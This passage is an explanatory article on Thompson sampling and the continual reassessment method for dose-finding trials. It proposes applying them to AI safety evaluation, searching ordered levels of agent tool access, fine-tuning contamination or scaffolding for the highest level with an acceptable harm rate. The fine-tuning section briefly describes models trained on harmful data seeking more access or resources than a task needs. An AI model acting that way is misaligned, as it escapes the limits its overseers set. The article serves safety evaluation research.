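# Thompson sampling with monotone toxicity as a way to find the highest safe intensity of an AI intervention

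## What is being searched for?

Dose finding is the part of drug development in which researchers decide how much of a new drug to give. Too small a dose doesn't help the patient and too large a dose causes harm, so researchers in early cancer trials usually look for the highest dose whose risk of serious side effects is still tolerable. Some statisticians now treat this search as a multi-armed bandit problem, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice among options whose value is unknown. One method they use, Thompson sampling, comes from the bandit literature and picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far.

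People who test AI systems for safety face a similar search. They may want to know how many tools an AI agent can have, how far a customer can retrain a model, or how much software a developer can build around it, before harmful behaviour becomes too frequent.

### The phase I trial

A phase I trial is the first test of a drug in people. Phase II checks in larger groups whether the drug works, and phase III compares it with existing treatments. Phase I volunteers are usually healthy, but cancer drugs can be so harmful that investigators enrol patients instead. The patients in first-in-human cancer trials have no other treatment option, according to *GUIP1*, a paper on software for planning such trials.

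The investigators mainly record whether each patient has a dose-limiting toxicity. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) defines this as an adverse event of grade 3 or higher on a standard five-grade scale, where grade 5 is death. Investigators usually decide in advance which events count and watch for them during the first cycle of treatment.

The trials are small, often with about 20 to 50 patients and sometimes fewer. Li and colleagues reviewed 256 oncology trials from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 57% enrolled at least 20 people, and 99% had at most ten patients with a dose-limiting toxicity. So almost all the evidence at this stage about a drug's danger in humans comes from a handful of bad events.

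Investigators test doses on one cohort at a time, where a cohort is a small group of patients who all receive the same dose. The first cohort gets a dose that animal data suggest is safe, and its results decide what the next cohort gets. With enough patients, investigators could instead measure the toxicity of every dose by splitting patients evenly across them. They don't because of an ethical objection that Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019) give in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, which is that patients on the highest doses would suffer severe toxicity and patients on the lowest would get a treatment that does not work. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* also treats rapid escalation as a key principle, because slow escalation leaves more patients on doses too low to help them.

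### Two definitions of the target

Aziz and colleagues describe a trial in which physicians choose K doses, with K usually between 3 and 10, and number them from lowest to highest. Dose k has an unknown toxicity probability p_k. Before the trial, the investigators fix a target toxicity rate θ, typically between 0.2 and 0.35. Patient t receives dose D_t, and the result X_t is 1 if toxicity occurs and 0 if it does not. In the model, X_t equals 1 with the toxicity probability of dose D_t, independently of the other patients' results.

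The maximum tolerated dose (MTD), in this model, is the dose whose toxicity probability lies closest to the target:

MTD = the k that minimises |p_k − θ|

The name suggests something else, namely the highest dose that stays within the limit:

Highest safe dose = the largest k with p_k ≤ θ

Clinical researchers use both definitions of the MTD. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) defines it as the maximum dose with a toxicity probability below the target. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, a practical guide, first defines it as the highest dose that controls the risk, then adds that in practice investigators look for the dose whose risk equals the target. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* notes that in North America the MTD is the dose recommended for phase II, while elsewhere it is the level above that one. In the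 bandit papers, the term nearly always means the dose whose toxicity probability is closest to the target θ, even if that probability exceeds θ.

Suppose three doses have toxicities of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.33, and θ is 0.30. Dose 3 is 0.03 away from the target and dose 2 is 0.05 away, so dose 3 is the MTD although its risk exceeds the limit. The highest safe dose is dose 2. Other sets of toxicities pull the definitions further apart, or bring them together:

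| Toxicity probabilities, lowest dose first | MTD (closest to 0.30) | Highest safe dose (at most 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.25, 0.33 | dose 3 | dose 2 |
| 0.05, 0.50 | dose 2 | dose 1 |
| 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 | dose 1 | none |
| 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 | dose 3 | dose 3 |

An oncologist can accept the overshoot in the top row. The patients are gravely ill, and a stronger dose of a traditional cancer drug probably does more against the tumour, so three extra points of risk may be justified. Garivier, Ménard and Rossi (2017), in *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging*, analyse both versions of the problem and remark that practitioners do not seem to give priority to the highest dose below the limit.

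A safety evaluator instead treats θ as a ceiling, perhaps one that a developer has promised to respect before releasing a product. A failure rate of 33% breaks a 30% ceiling, and the excess can be larger. If the levels are widely spaced, the level whose failure rate is closest to θ can fail up to twice as often as θ allows, even when a safe level exists. If every level is too dangerous, the closest-dose definition still selects one, but an evaluator needs to be able to conclude that no level is safe. The search in safety work is therefore for the highest safe level.

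Garivier and colleagues show that when toxicity rises with dose, finding the highest safe dose is the simpler of the two problems. If the tolerated chance of error is very small, an efficient trial concentrates on two doses, the highest one under the limit and the one directly above it. The number of patients it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between each dose's toxicity and the limit. Their bound on this number assumes normally distributed measurements. In the equivalent calculation for yes-or-no results, with toxicities of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.33, at least about 1,100 patients are needed on average by any method that keeps its chance of error to 10% whatever the true toxicities are. A trial of 30 people is far too small to distinguish dose 2 from dose 3 reliably here, which may be one reason the choice of definition has troubled clinicians so little. The choice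 matters more to anyone who can do thousands of test runs.

### Arms, beliefs and order

The multi-armed bandit is named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, each with an unknown payout, and must decide which lever to pull next. In dose finding, each dose is an arm. The model goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson on comparing two treatments, and most work since then has looked for the arm with the largest average reward. Dose finding instead looks for an arm somewhere in the middle, near a toxicity threshold, because the least toxic dose is already known (it is the lowest) and is of little use to patients.

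Thompson sampling is a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing which toxicity rates are plausible before any data arrive, and updates it after each result into a posterior. The simplest prior gives every rate between 0 and 1 equal weight, separately for each dose. After N patients and S toxicities at a dose, the posterior for its toxicity rate is the Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1. For example, one toxicity among six patients gives a posterior with a mean of 0.25 and a 67% probability that the true rate is at or below the limit of 0.30.

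If the doses have separate priors, six patients at dose 2 provide no information about dose 3. The monotonicity assumption, p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … ≤ p_K, connects the doses by requiring that toxicity never falls as the dose rises. A run of toxicities at dose 2 is then evidence against all higher doses, and a run without toxicities at dose 3 suggests that doses 1 and 2 are safe too. An investigator can build this assumption into the prior by giving zero probability to any set of toxicity rates that violates this order. Sharing information between doses is useful with so few patients, and Li and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed made the assumption.

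Monotonicity, the assumption that harm never falls as intensity rises, is natural for a single traditional cancer drug, a poison that kills cells. It is less natural for combinations of drugs, where, as Aziz and colleagues acknowledge, there may be no obvious order. A combination with more of one drug and less of another is neither a higher dose nor a lower one. Monotonicity also gives "the highest safe level" its ordinary meaning, because it implies that every level below a safe one is safe too. Without it, a safe level can be above a dangerous one.

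Any dose-finding method has to choose a dose for each patient during the trial, which is called allocation, and name a dose at the end, which is called recommendation. Researchers who compare methods by simulation report both how often the recommendation is correct and what share of patients received each dose. A method can recommend well but allocate badly, or the reverse, because learning about a doubtful dose means giving it to somebody. An AI evaluator may weigh the two differently, since a failure inside a sealed test environment need not hurt anyone.

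### The 3+3 rule

Most investigators use no bandit and no posterior. In the review by Li and colleagues, 74% of trials followed the 3+3 design, a rule simple enough to run from a card:

1. Give the lowest dose to three patients.
2. If none of them has a toxicity, move up to the next dose and repeat.
3. If exactly one does, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up if there is still only one toxicity among the six, and otherwise stop.
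4. If two or more of the first three have a toxicity, stop at once.

When the trial stops, the investigators recommend the dose below the one that failed. If the lowest dose failed, they conclude that all doses are too toxic. In some trials, they first expand the group at the lower dose to six patients and accept that dose only if at most one of the six has a toxicity.

The rule takes no target rate as an input. Aziz and colleagues describe it as suited to θ = 0.33, while Li and colleagues say its usual working limit is one patient in six, half that rate. It also bases each decision only on results at the current dose, without using those from earlier patients at other doses.

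Under this design, a dose with toxicity p passes with probability (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³. The first term is the chance of no toxicity in three patients, and the second is the chance of one toxicity in six patients. For toxicities of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.33, the probability of passing is 91%, 60% and 43%. If the investigators name the top dose whenever it passes, and skip the extra check, the trial ends with dose 1 in 36% of cases, dose 2 in 31%, dose 3 in 24% and no dose in 9%, so the most common result is dose 1 rather than the highest safe dose.

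The main alternative is the continual reassessment method (CRM), which fits a curve to all the data and always gives the dose whose estimated toxicity is currently closest to θ. Only about 10% of the reviewed trials used model-based designs like this. These designs require repeated model fitting, and many practitioners consider their decisions a black box.

### Three ladders for AI systems

In the AI version of the model, the patient becomes a run, which is one attempt by the system at a test task. The dose becomes an intensity level, one of an ordered series of settings. Toxicity becomes a harmful outcome, which is a safety failure defined beforehand, and p_k is the probability that a run at level k ends in such a failure.

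Tool access is the most familiar case. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as programs for reading a calendar or sending mail. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) graded real tools on a five-level risk scale by the security exposure their permissions and effects create. In one of their examples, a tool that only reads the calendar can answer a question about a user's schedule, while a workspace-wide tool could also answer it by going through unrelated emails and files. A ladder might start with calendar reading only, then add reading email and files, then sending and editing, and finally administrator rights. Each level keeps all the tools of the level below, so the levels have a clear order, which drug combinations can lack. The harmful outcome could be that the agent exposes or alters data the task did not require.

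In fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, the intensity levels can be numbers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varied the share of subtly harmful answers, and called that share the "dose". One model, Qwen3.5-9B, received eleven doses between 0% and 100%. The number of examples and the amount of training stayed fixed, and each larger dose contained all the harmful answers of the smaller ones. A harmful outcome here might be a reply in which the model seeks more access or resources than its task needs. Nobody wants harmful answers in a training set, so the highest safe dose is a tolerance, meaning the most contamination a developer could overlook and still have an acceptable model.

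Scaffolding is the software around a model that splits up tasks, calls the model repeatedly and passes results along. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compares four arrangements "from minimal to complex". The first is a direct call to the model. The second is ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the third, a second copy of the model criticises a draft before the first may revise it. The fourth is map-reduce, which divides a task into pieces, answers them in separate calls and combines the answers. The harmful outcome is an unsafe answer to a benchmark question. This ladder is the most doubtful of the three as an ordering, because a critic is a different kind of component from a tool loop and was added to catch unsafe answers.

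### An untried application

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a dose-finding bandit on ladders like these, so the application is a proposal. Kaplan tested a fixed series of doses, and Gringras tested six models in all four arrangements and checked for a dose-response trend afterwards. Neither used the results at one level to choose which level to try next.

Some related work contains parts of this idea. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a controller for language models with a grid of thresholds that govern how readily a model acts instead of abstaining. The controller deploys the most permissive threshold certified as safe on the evidence so far, and relies on an ordering much like monotonicity, in which every threshold below a safe one is also safe. But it assesses all the thresholds together, so it does not need to choose which one to test next. *Efficient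 Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) does choose which simulations to run, using threshold bandits, which look for all the arms on the desired side of a set value. However, it studies how well a perception system must perform, not how intense an intervention can safely be.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) uses a posterior to set the share of users who get a new software release at each stage, keeping the chance of exhausting a fixed risk budget low. The number of people exposed goes up while the product stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes testing agents level by level, but by default it starts at the highest level, where the agent gets no help from a user, and it scores task success instead of harm. So far, most work connecting dose-finding and AI has applied AI to dose-finding rather than using dose-finding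 methods on AI. For example, *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 617 dose-finding trials to test how well language models can choose a trial design.

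## How does Thompson sampling choose the next dose?

Under Thompson's 1933 rule for two treatments, a doctor uses the results so far to calculate the probability that the second treatment has the higher success rate. The higher that probability, the more likely the next patient is to receive the second treatment. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), technology companies rediscovered the rule in the 2000s and now use it widely for tasks such as allocating web traffic.

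To apply the rule to dose finding, Aziz and colleagues changed only the definition of the best option, making it the MTD. The investigator chooses each dose with a probability equal to its posterior probability of being the MTD. *Bandit Algorithms for Early-Stage Clinical Trials* (Kaufmann, 2022) describes an equivalent method, in which the investigator draws a set of toxicities at random from the posterior and gives the dose that would be the MTD if those were the true toxicities.

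Many other bandit algorithms are harder to adapt to dose finding. For example, upper-confidence-bound methods calculate a confidence interval for each arm and choose the arm with the highest plausible reward. In dose finding, the intervals of several doses may contain θ. Any of those doses could match θ exactly, so the method has no natural way to rank them.

### One draw per dose

The simplest version, Independent Thompson Sampling, gives every dose its own uniform prior, so each dose has a separate Beta posterior. For each new patient, the investigator does the following:

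1. Draw one random value from each dose's posterior.
2. Give the patient the dose whose value is closest to θ.
3. Record whether a toxicity occurs and update the posterior of that dose.

Thompson sampling explores less as it collects data. The draws for an untested dose can land anywhere between 0 and 1, so sometimes one lands closest to θ and the algorithm tries that dose. After many patients, the draws for a dose cluster around its observed toxicity rate. If that rate is far from θ, the algorithm rarely chooses the dose again.

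A small trial shows the weakness of this version. Suppose there are six doses, θ is 0.30, and three patients have taken dose 1 without a toxicity. The next patient has a 24% chance of receiving dose 1 and a 15% chance of receiving each of the other five. Dose 6 is as likely as dose 2 because the algorithm does not account for dose 6 being stronger.

The draws also vary widely when there are few patients. With one toxicity among six patients, 90% of draws fall between 0.05 and 0.52, a range that includes both very mild and very dangerous doses. Kojima (2022), in *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, identifies this as a problem for trials of about 20 to 40 patients and addresses it by redrawing any value that lies more than a set distance from the dose's observed toxicity rate.

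### One curve for all the doses

The monotone version replaces the separate posteriors with a single curve that passes through all the doses. Aziz and colleagues use a two-parameter logistic model, a common choice in dose finding:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁u_k))

Here u_k is the "effective dose", a fixed number assigned to dose k. The parameter β₀ moves the whole curve up or down, and β₁ controls how steeply toxicity rises from one dose to the next. The prior for β₀ is normal with mean 0 and variance 100, and the prior for β₁ is exponential with mean 1, which allows only positive values. Because β₁ is positive and the effective doses increase, every curve the model can produce rises with dose, which is how the algorithm enforces monotonicity.

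The effective doses are not milligrams. Physicians first guess the toxicity of each dose, and the statistician then chooses the u_k so that the curve passes through those guesses when β₀ and β₁ equal their prior means of 0 and 1. This gives

u_k = ln(guess / (1 − guess))

In their simulations, Aziz and colleagues used guesses of 0.06, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, which give effective doses of about −2.75, −1.99, −1.39, −0.85, −0.41 and 0. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, call the guesses a skeleton and point out that the drug's actual dose scale does not matter. But guesses that are too close together slow escalation, and guesses that are too far apart make the trial converge poorly on the MTD.

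To choose a dose, the investigator draws one pair (β₀, β₁) from the posterior, calculates the toxicity of every dose on that curve, and gives the dose whose toxicity is closest to θ. Suppose the draw is β₀ = −0.5 and β₁ = 1.2. The six toxicities are about 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.38, and with θ at 0.30 the patient receives dose 5. The posterior has no simple formula, so Aziz and colleagues generate the draws by computer simulation.

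A toxicity at any dose makes curves with a high β₀ more probable, which raises the estimated toxicity at all the other doses too. Sharing information this way restricts the shape of the curve. The model can shift and stretch the physicians' guesses, but it cannot change the relative spacing of the effective doses. It would fit badly if the first three doses were almost equally safe and the fourth very dangerous, even though that pattern is monotone.

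Dose 6 has an effective dose of 0, so its toxicity depends on β₀ alone. The wide prior on β₀, with a variance of 100, gives about a 65% probability that this toxicity is below 1% or above 99%. Most curves drawn before the trial are therefore close to 0 at every dose, which makes dose 6 the MTD, or close to 1 at every dose, which makes dose 1 the MTD. An unrestricted draw before the first patient would select dose 1 or dose 6 about nine times in ten.

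In their simulations, Aziz and colleagues avoided this with a start-up phase, in which every design begins at the lowest dose and moves up until the first toxicity. They also treated patients in cohorts of three, making one draw per cohort and updating the posterior after all three results.

The target is simple to change. Kaufmann (2022) notes in *On multi-armed bandit algorithms for (early stage) clinical trials* that Thompson sampling can work with any definition of the best dose, provided there is a posterior to sample from. To search for the highest safe level, an evaluator would draw a curve in the same way and choose the largest k with p_k ≤ θ. This can change which dose a draw selects. If β₀ is −0.7 instead of −0.5 in the example above, doses 5 and 6 have toxicities of about 0.23 and 0.33. Dose 6 is closest to 0.30, but dose 5 is the highest safe dose. The evaluator would also need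 a rule for draws in which no level is safe, such as running the lowest level or pausing the test.

### The continual reassessment method

The CRM can use the same curve, priors and effective doses. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced it in *Continual reassessment method* (1990), proposing to concentrate the experiment at the current best estimate of the target dose. In the version that Aziz and colleagues use for comparison, the investigator calculates the posterior means of β₀ and β₁, inserts them into the formula, and gives the dose whose toxicity on the resulting curve is closest to θ. There is no random draw, so the same results always lead to the same dose.

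| | Thompson sampling | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Curve used for the next dose | one drawn at random from the posterior | the one given by the posterior means |
| Same data, same dose? | not always | always |
| Dose named at the end | closest to θ on the posterior-mean curve | closest to θ on the posterior-mean curve |

The argument for randomising comes from simpler bandit problems. Kaufmann considers a doctor who tries each of two treatments once, then always gives the one with the better record. If the better treatment fails on its first patient and the worse one succeeds, the doctor never goes back. With true success rates of 60% and 40%, this happens in 16% of trials, however long the trial runs. Thompson sampling keeps some chance of returning to the treatment the doctor dropped.

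It is less clear whether dose finding needs this protection, because the CRM fits one curve to all the doses, and a result at one dose can change the estimate for a dose that nobody has taken recently. Kaufmann lists the need for exploration as an open question.

Methods that don't use randomness can also make large jumps in dose. Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial with five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg/m² per day, and a target toxicity rate of 33%. The first three patients took the lowest dose and none had a dose-limiting toxicity, so the CRM selected the highest dose for the next cohort. The investigators were not comfortable with this and gave 3 mg/m² instead. The trial eventually settled on 5 mg/m², where four of twelve patients had a dose-limiting toxicity.

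That trial used a one-parameter curve. According to Wheeler and colleagues, one-parameter models tend to escalate faster, which makes trials more efficient but riskier for patients, while two-parameter models describe the whole curve better but may take longer to find the MTD. They also mention a more cautious rule, in which the investigator aims for the highest safe dose by giving the one whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target without exceeding it.

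### Two ways to limit the draw

Since unrestricted Thompson sampling can give a patient a very high dose by chance, Aziz and colleagues propose two restricted variants.

The first, TS(ε), keeps the draw close to the CRM's choice. An ordinary Thompson draw proposes a dose, and the investigator uses the posterior-mean curve to compare its toxicity with that of the dose the CRM would give. If the two toxicities are within ε of each other, the patient receives the proposed dose. Otherwise the investigator draws again. After 50 rejections, the patient receives the least toxic of the 50 proposed doses.

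The procedure is the CRM at ε = 0 and unrestricted Thompson sampling at ε = 1. Aziz and colleagues reported results for ε = 0.05 and found that 0.02 and 0.1 performed similarly. The effect of ε depends on how far apart the doses are in estimated toxicity. Suppose the posterior-mean curve matches the physicians' guesses of 0.06, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, with θ at 0.30. The CRM gives dose 4, and the neighbouring doses, at 0.20 and 0.40, are both outside the permitted range of 0.25 to 0.35. TS(0.05) therefore also gives dose 4, unless all 50 draws miss it. If the curve is very flat, however, several doses fit within the range, and the rule allows the investigator to skip an untested one.

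The second variant, TS_A, restricts the doses themselves. The investigator estimates the probability that each dose is the MTD, sets this probability to zero for every dose outside an admissible set, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. A dose is admissible if it meets two conditions:

1. Patients have already received it, or it is the lowest dose that nobody has received yet.
2. The posterior probability that it is more toxic than the MTD is at most c₁.

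The first condition rules out skipping doses. The second is fairly permissive. Aziz and colleagues set c₁ to 0.8, so it excludes a dose only when the model gives more than an 80% probability that the dose is above the MTD. They found that performance was similar at 0.6 and 0.9 but worse when c₁ was too small.

The second condition compares each dose with the MTD, whose toxicity may exceed θ, so it doesn't cap toxicity directly. The lowest dose can never be more toxic than the MTD, so it is always admissible, even when the evidence shows that every dose is far too toxic. For trials that also measure whether the drug works, Aziz and colleagues instead require the probability that p_k > θ to be at most c₁. This condition suits a safety evaluator better because it can leave the admissible set empty, which gives the evaluator a reason to stop.

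### A worked example with four levels

Suppose an evaluator is testing an AI agent at four levels of tool access and will tolerate harmful outcomes in at most 10% of runs, so θ = 0.10. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only four curves are possible and the evaluator initially considers them equally likely. Each curve reaches exactly 0.10 at a different level, and that level is both the MTD and the highest safe level for that curve.

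| Curve | Harm rates at levels 1 to 4 | Highest safe level | Probability after 10 clean runs at level 1 | Probability after 10 more runs at level 2, two harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The evaluator begins with ten runs at level 1, and none is harmful. The probability of this result is 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.35, under curve A, and about 0.60, 0.82 and 0.90 under curves B, C and D. Since the curves started out equally likely, dividing each of these numbers by their sum gives the new probabilities of 0.13, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.34.

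Unrestricted Thompson sampling now draws one of the curves and runs that curve's best level. About a third of the time, it draws curve D and jumps to level 4, although the only evidence is ten clean runs at the mildest level. Averaged over the four curves, the harm rate at level 4 is 33%, more than three times the limit.

If the evaluator forbids skipping levels, only levels 1 and 2 are available. The evaluator rescales their probabilities of being the best level from 0.13 and 0.22 to 37% and 63%. Suppose the draw selects level 2, and two of ten runs there are harmful. The evaluator multiplies each curve's previous probability by p²(1 − p)⁸, where p is the curve's harm rate at level 2, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Curve D's probability falls from 0.34 to 0.05 because its harm rate at this level is only 2%. Curve B is now the most probable, at 0.43.

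The evaluator next checks which levels remain admissible if the chance of exceeding θ may be at most 0.5:

| Level | Curves on which it exceeds 0.10 | Chance of exceeding 0.10 | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | yes |
| 2 | A | 0.30 | yes |
| 3 | A, B | 0.73 | no |
| 4 | A, B, C | 0.95 | no |

Levels 1 and 2 remain, and the next batch of runs goes to level 1 with probability 41% and to level 2 with probability 59%.

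The result depends heavily on the cap. With Aziz and colleagues' cap of 0.8, level 3 would also be admissible, since it is the next untested level and its 0.73 is under the cap. The evaluator would then run it with a probability of about 24%, although its average harm rate is 30%. A cap that performs well in simulated cancer trials can be much too loose for an evaluator who treats θ as a ceiling.

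The example also assumes that level 1 is safe, because no curve has a harm rate above 0.10 at that level. The evaluator could therefore never conclude that every level is too dangerous unless the model included at least one more curve, with a harm rate above 0.10 at level 1.

### Naming a dose at the end

Random draws are useful for allocating runs but make a poor final answer. If the evaluator in the example stopped after 20 runs and reported the next draw, the answer would be level 1 or level 2 with roughly equal probability.

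For the logistic version, Aziz and colleagues therefore recommend the dose closest to θ on the posterior-mean curve, the same rule as in the CRM. This rule can select a dose that nobody has taken, because it chooses from all K doses and not only the admissible ones. For the independent version, they suggest either the dose whose observed toxicity rate is closest to θ or the dose that most patients received.

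Reasonable rules can disagree when there is little data. In the four-level example, the average harm rates after 20 runs are about 0.056 at level 1 and 0.145 at level 2. A rule based on averages selects level 1, which is closer to 0.10 by less than 0.001. But level 2 is the most probable answer, because curve B has the highest posterior probability. Level 2 has a 30% chance of exceeding the limit, so a cautious evaluator would probably report level 1 or continue testing.

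An algorithm designed only to recommend a good dose would allocate patients differently. Aziz and colleagues adapt one called Sequential Halving. In each round, it tests all the remaining doses equally often, then discards the half whose observed toxicities are furthest from θ. With six doses and 36 patients, it would give every dose to two patients, then the remaining three doses to four patients each, and the remaining two to six patients each. The bound on its chance of error falls exponentially with the number of patients. But two patients would receive the most toxic dose before there was any evidence that it was tolerable, which Aziz and colleagues consider highly unethical.

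### What the theorems guarantee

Aziz and colleagues prove two theorems about how often patients receive a dose other than the MTD. Both use the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily yes-or-no results with a true rate x can be told apart from results with a rate y:

kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

The closer the two rates are, the smaller the divergence and the more patients it takes to distinguish them.

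Theorem 1 is an upper bound for Independent Thompson Sampling. Let N_k(n) be the number of patients, among the first n, who receive a wrong dose k. For any δ > 0, its average satisfies

E[N_k(n)] ≤ (1 + δ) ln(n) / kl(p_k, d_k) + C

The constant C does not depend on n but may be large. d_k is the toxicity that dose k would need to tie with the MTD. Two values would tie, one on each side of θ, and d_k is the one closer to p_k. For example, if θ is 0.30 and the MTD has a toxicity of 0.28, a dose with a toxicity of 0.32 would be equally good. For a wrong dose with a toxicity of 0.40, d_k is therefore 0.32.

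Since ln(n) grows much more slowly than n, the share of patients on wrong doses falls towards zero in a long enough trial.

Theorem 2 gives the matching lower bound for every "uniformly efficient" algorithm, meaning one whose wrong allocations grow more slowly than any power of n, whatever the true toxicities are. For such an algorithm, the ratio of E[N_k(n)] to ln(n) cannot stay below 1/kl(p_k, d_k) as n grows. In the example with toxicities of 0.28 and 0.40, this bound is about 71. In the long run, no uniformly efficient algorithm makes fewer wrong allocations than Independent Thompson Sampling, apart from lower-order terms.

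The lower bound does not apply when the MTD's toxicity is exactly θ. The proof changes the toxicity of dose k slightly so that dose k becomes the only MTD, which is impossible here because no dose can be closer to θ than an exact match. Theorem 1 still applies.

The upper bound is uninformative at the size of a real trial. Suppose θ = 0.30, the MTD has a toxicity of exactly 0.30, and a wrong dose has a toxicity of 0.40. Then kl(0.40, 0.30) is about 0.0226, and its reciprocal is about 44. With 36 patients, ln(36) is about 3.58, so the main term of the bound is about 159. The theorem therefore limits the number of patients who receive the wrong dose to about 159, plus a constant, which is no real limit in a trial of 36 patients.

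The main term is larger than the total number of patients until there are about 244 of them, and larger than a tenth of the total until there are about 3,600. An AI evaluator might well do that many runs, but the theorem still can't give a usable figure because the constant is unknown.

Theorem 1 also implies a bound on the chance of recommending the wrong dose, if the investigator picks the recommended dose at random from those given during the trial, weighting each by how many patients received it. That chance is at most a constant times ln(n)/n. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is not very informative either, because it falls below 1 only with a very large number of patients.

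The bound in Theorem 1 applies only to the independent version, which ignores the order of the doses. Aziz and colleagues prove no such bound for the logistic version, TS(ε) or TS_A, the algorithms they recommend for actual trials. The only results they cite for the CRM give conditions under which its recommendation eventually settles on the MTD. Kaufmann calls this "a big gap between theory and practice", and the evidence for the monotone versions comes from simulations.

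## How well does it work, and what does monotonicity save?

Aziz and colleagues tested their designs on nine simulated phase I scenarios, each with six doses, a target rate θ of 0.30 and 36 patients in cohorts of three. They ran every design 2,000 times per scenario. The physicians' guesses were the same in every scenario, so they were nearly right in some and far off in others.

### One scenario in detail

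In scenario 4, the true toxicities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.53. The toxicity of dose 3 equals θ, so dose 3 is both the MTD and the highest safe dose. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each design recommended each dose, and the percentage of patients who received a dose above the MTD.

| Design | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 (correct) | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Dose 6 | Patients on doses 4 to 6 |
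|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | 1.2 | 22.0 | 42.2 | 25.7 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 32 |
| Plain Thompson sampling | 1.2 | 19.6 | 40.1 | 28.2 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 36 |
| TS(0.05) | 2.1 | 19.9 | 44.1 | 24.9 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 27 |
| TS_A | 1.4 | 20.6 | 42.3 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 16 |
| Independent Thompson Sampling | 17.8 | 22.2 | 22.6 | 15.9 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 45 |
| 3+3 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | not reported |

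The four designs that fit a curve do about equally well. With 2,000 repetitions, a gap of less than about three percentage points could be chance, so these recommendations give no reason to prefer either Thompson sampling or the CRM. All four recommend the wrong dose more often than the right one, though they usually miss by only one dose.

Independent Thompson Sampling, which shares no information between doses, finds the right dose in 22.6% of trials, compared with 17% for picking a dose at random. Fitting a rising toxicity curve, which shares information between doses, nearly doubles the success rate. Some of that gain comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from monotonicity alone. The 3+3 design does no better than Independent Thompson Sampling, but it often stops before using 36 patients.

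### Where the caution comes from

Plain Thompson sampling gave 36% of patients a dose above the MTD, compared with 32% for the CRM. It gave 16% of patients dose 6, a larger share than received dose 4, probably because the wide prior makes many early draws extreme. TS_A reduced the share of patients given a dose above the MTD to 16%.

Both versions use the same posterior and differ only in the admissible set, so the low number of toxic allocations comes from that set, not from Thompson sampling. An investigator could easily add the same restriction to a CRM, but Aziz and colleagues did not test this, so their results can't show that randomising protects patients.

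Although TS_A allocated doses carefully, it still recommended a dose above the MTD in 36% of trials, about as often as the CRM did. It gave dose 6 to only 1.3% of patients, roughly one patient for every two trials, yet recommended it in 4.5% of trials. The final recommendation comes from the fitted curve, and when few patients have taken the high doses, the top of that curve is mostly extrapolation. An evaluator who treats θ as a ceiling would exceed it in more than a third of such trials.

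### The other eight scenarios

By Aziz and colleagues' count, plain Thompson sampling named the MTD more often than the CRM in three of the nine scenarios, and TS(0.05) and TS_A each did so in five. The margins matter more than the count:

| Scenario: toxicities, lowest dose first | MTD | CRM correct (%) | TS_A correct (%) | CRM patients above MTD (%) | TS_A patients above MTD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
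| 1: 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 | dose 1 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 30 | 24 |
| 2: 0.05, 0.12, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 | dose 4 | 53.9 | 44.3 | 29 | 16 |
| 3: 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.30 | dose 6 | 74.1 | 81.5 | none possible | none possible |
| 4: 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.47, 0.53 | dose 3 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 32 | 16 |
| 5: 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 | dose 2 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 44 | 30 |
| 6: 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.33, 0.39 | dose 4 | 29.1 | 28.5 | 42 | 17 |
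| 7: 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | dose 2 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 32 | 19 |
| 8: 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 | dose 3 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 26 | 16 |
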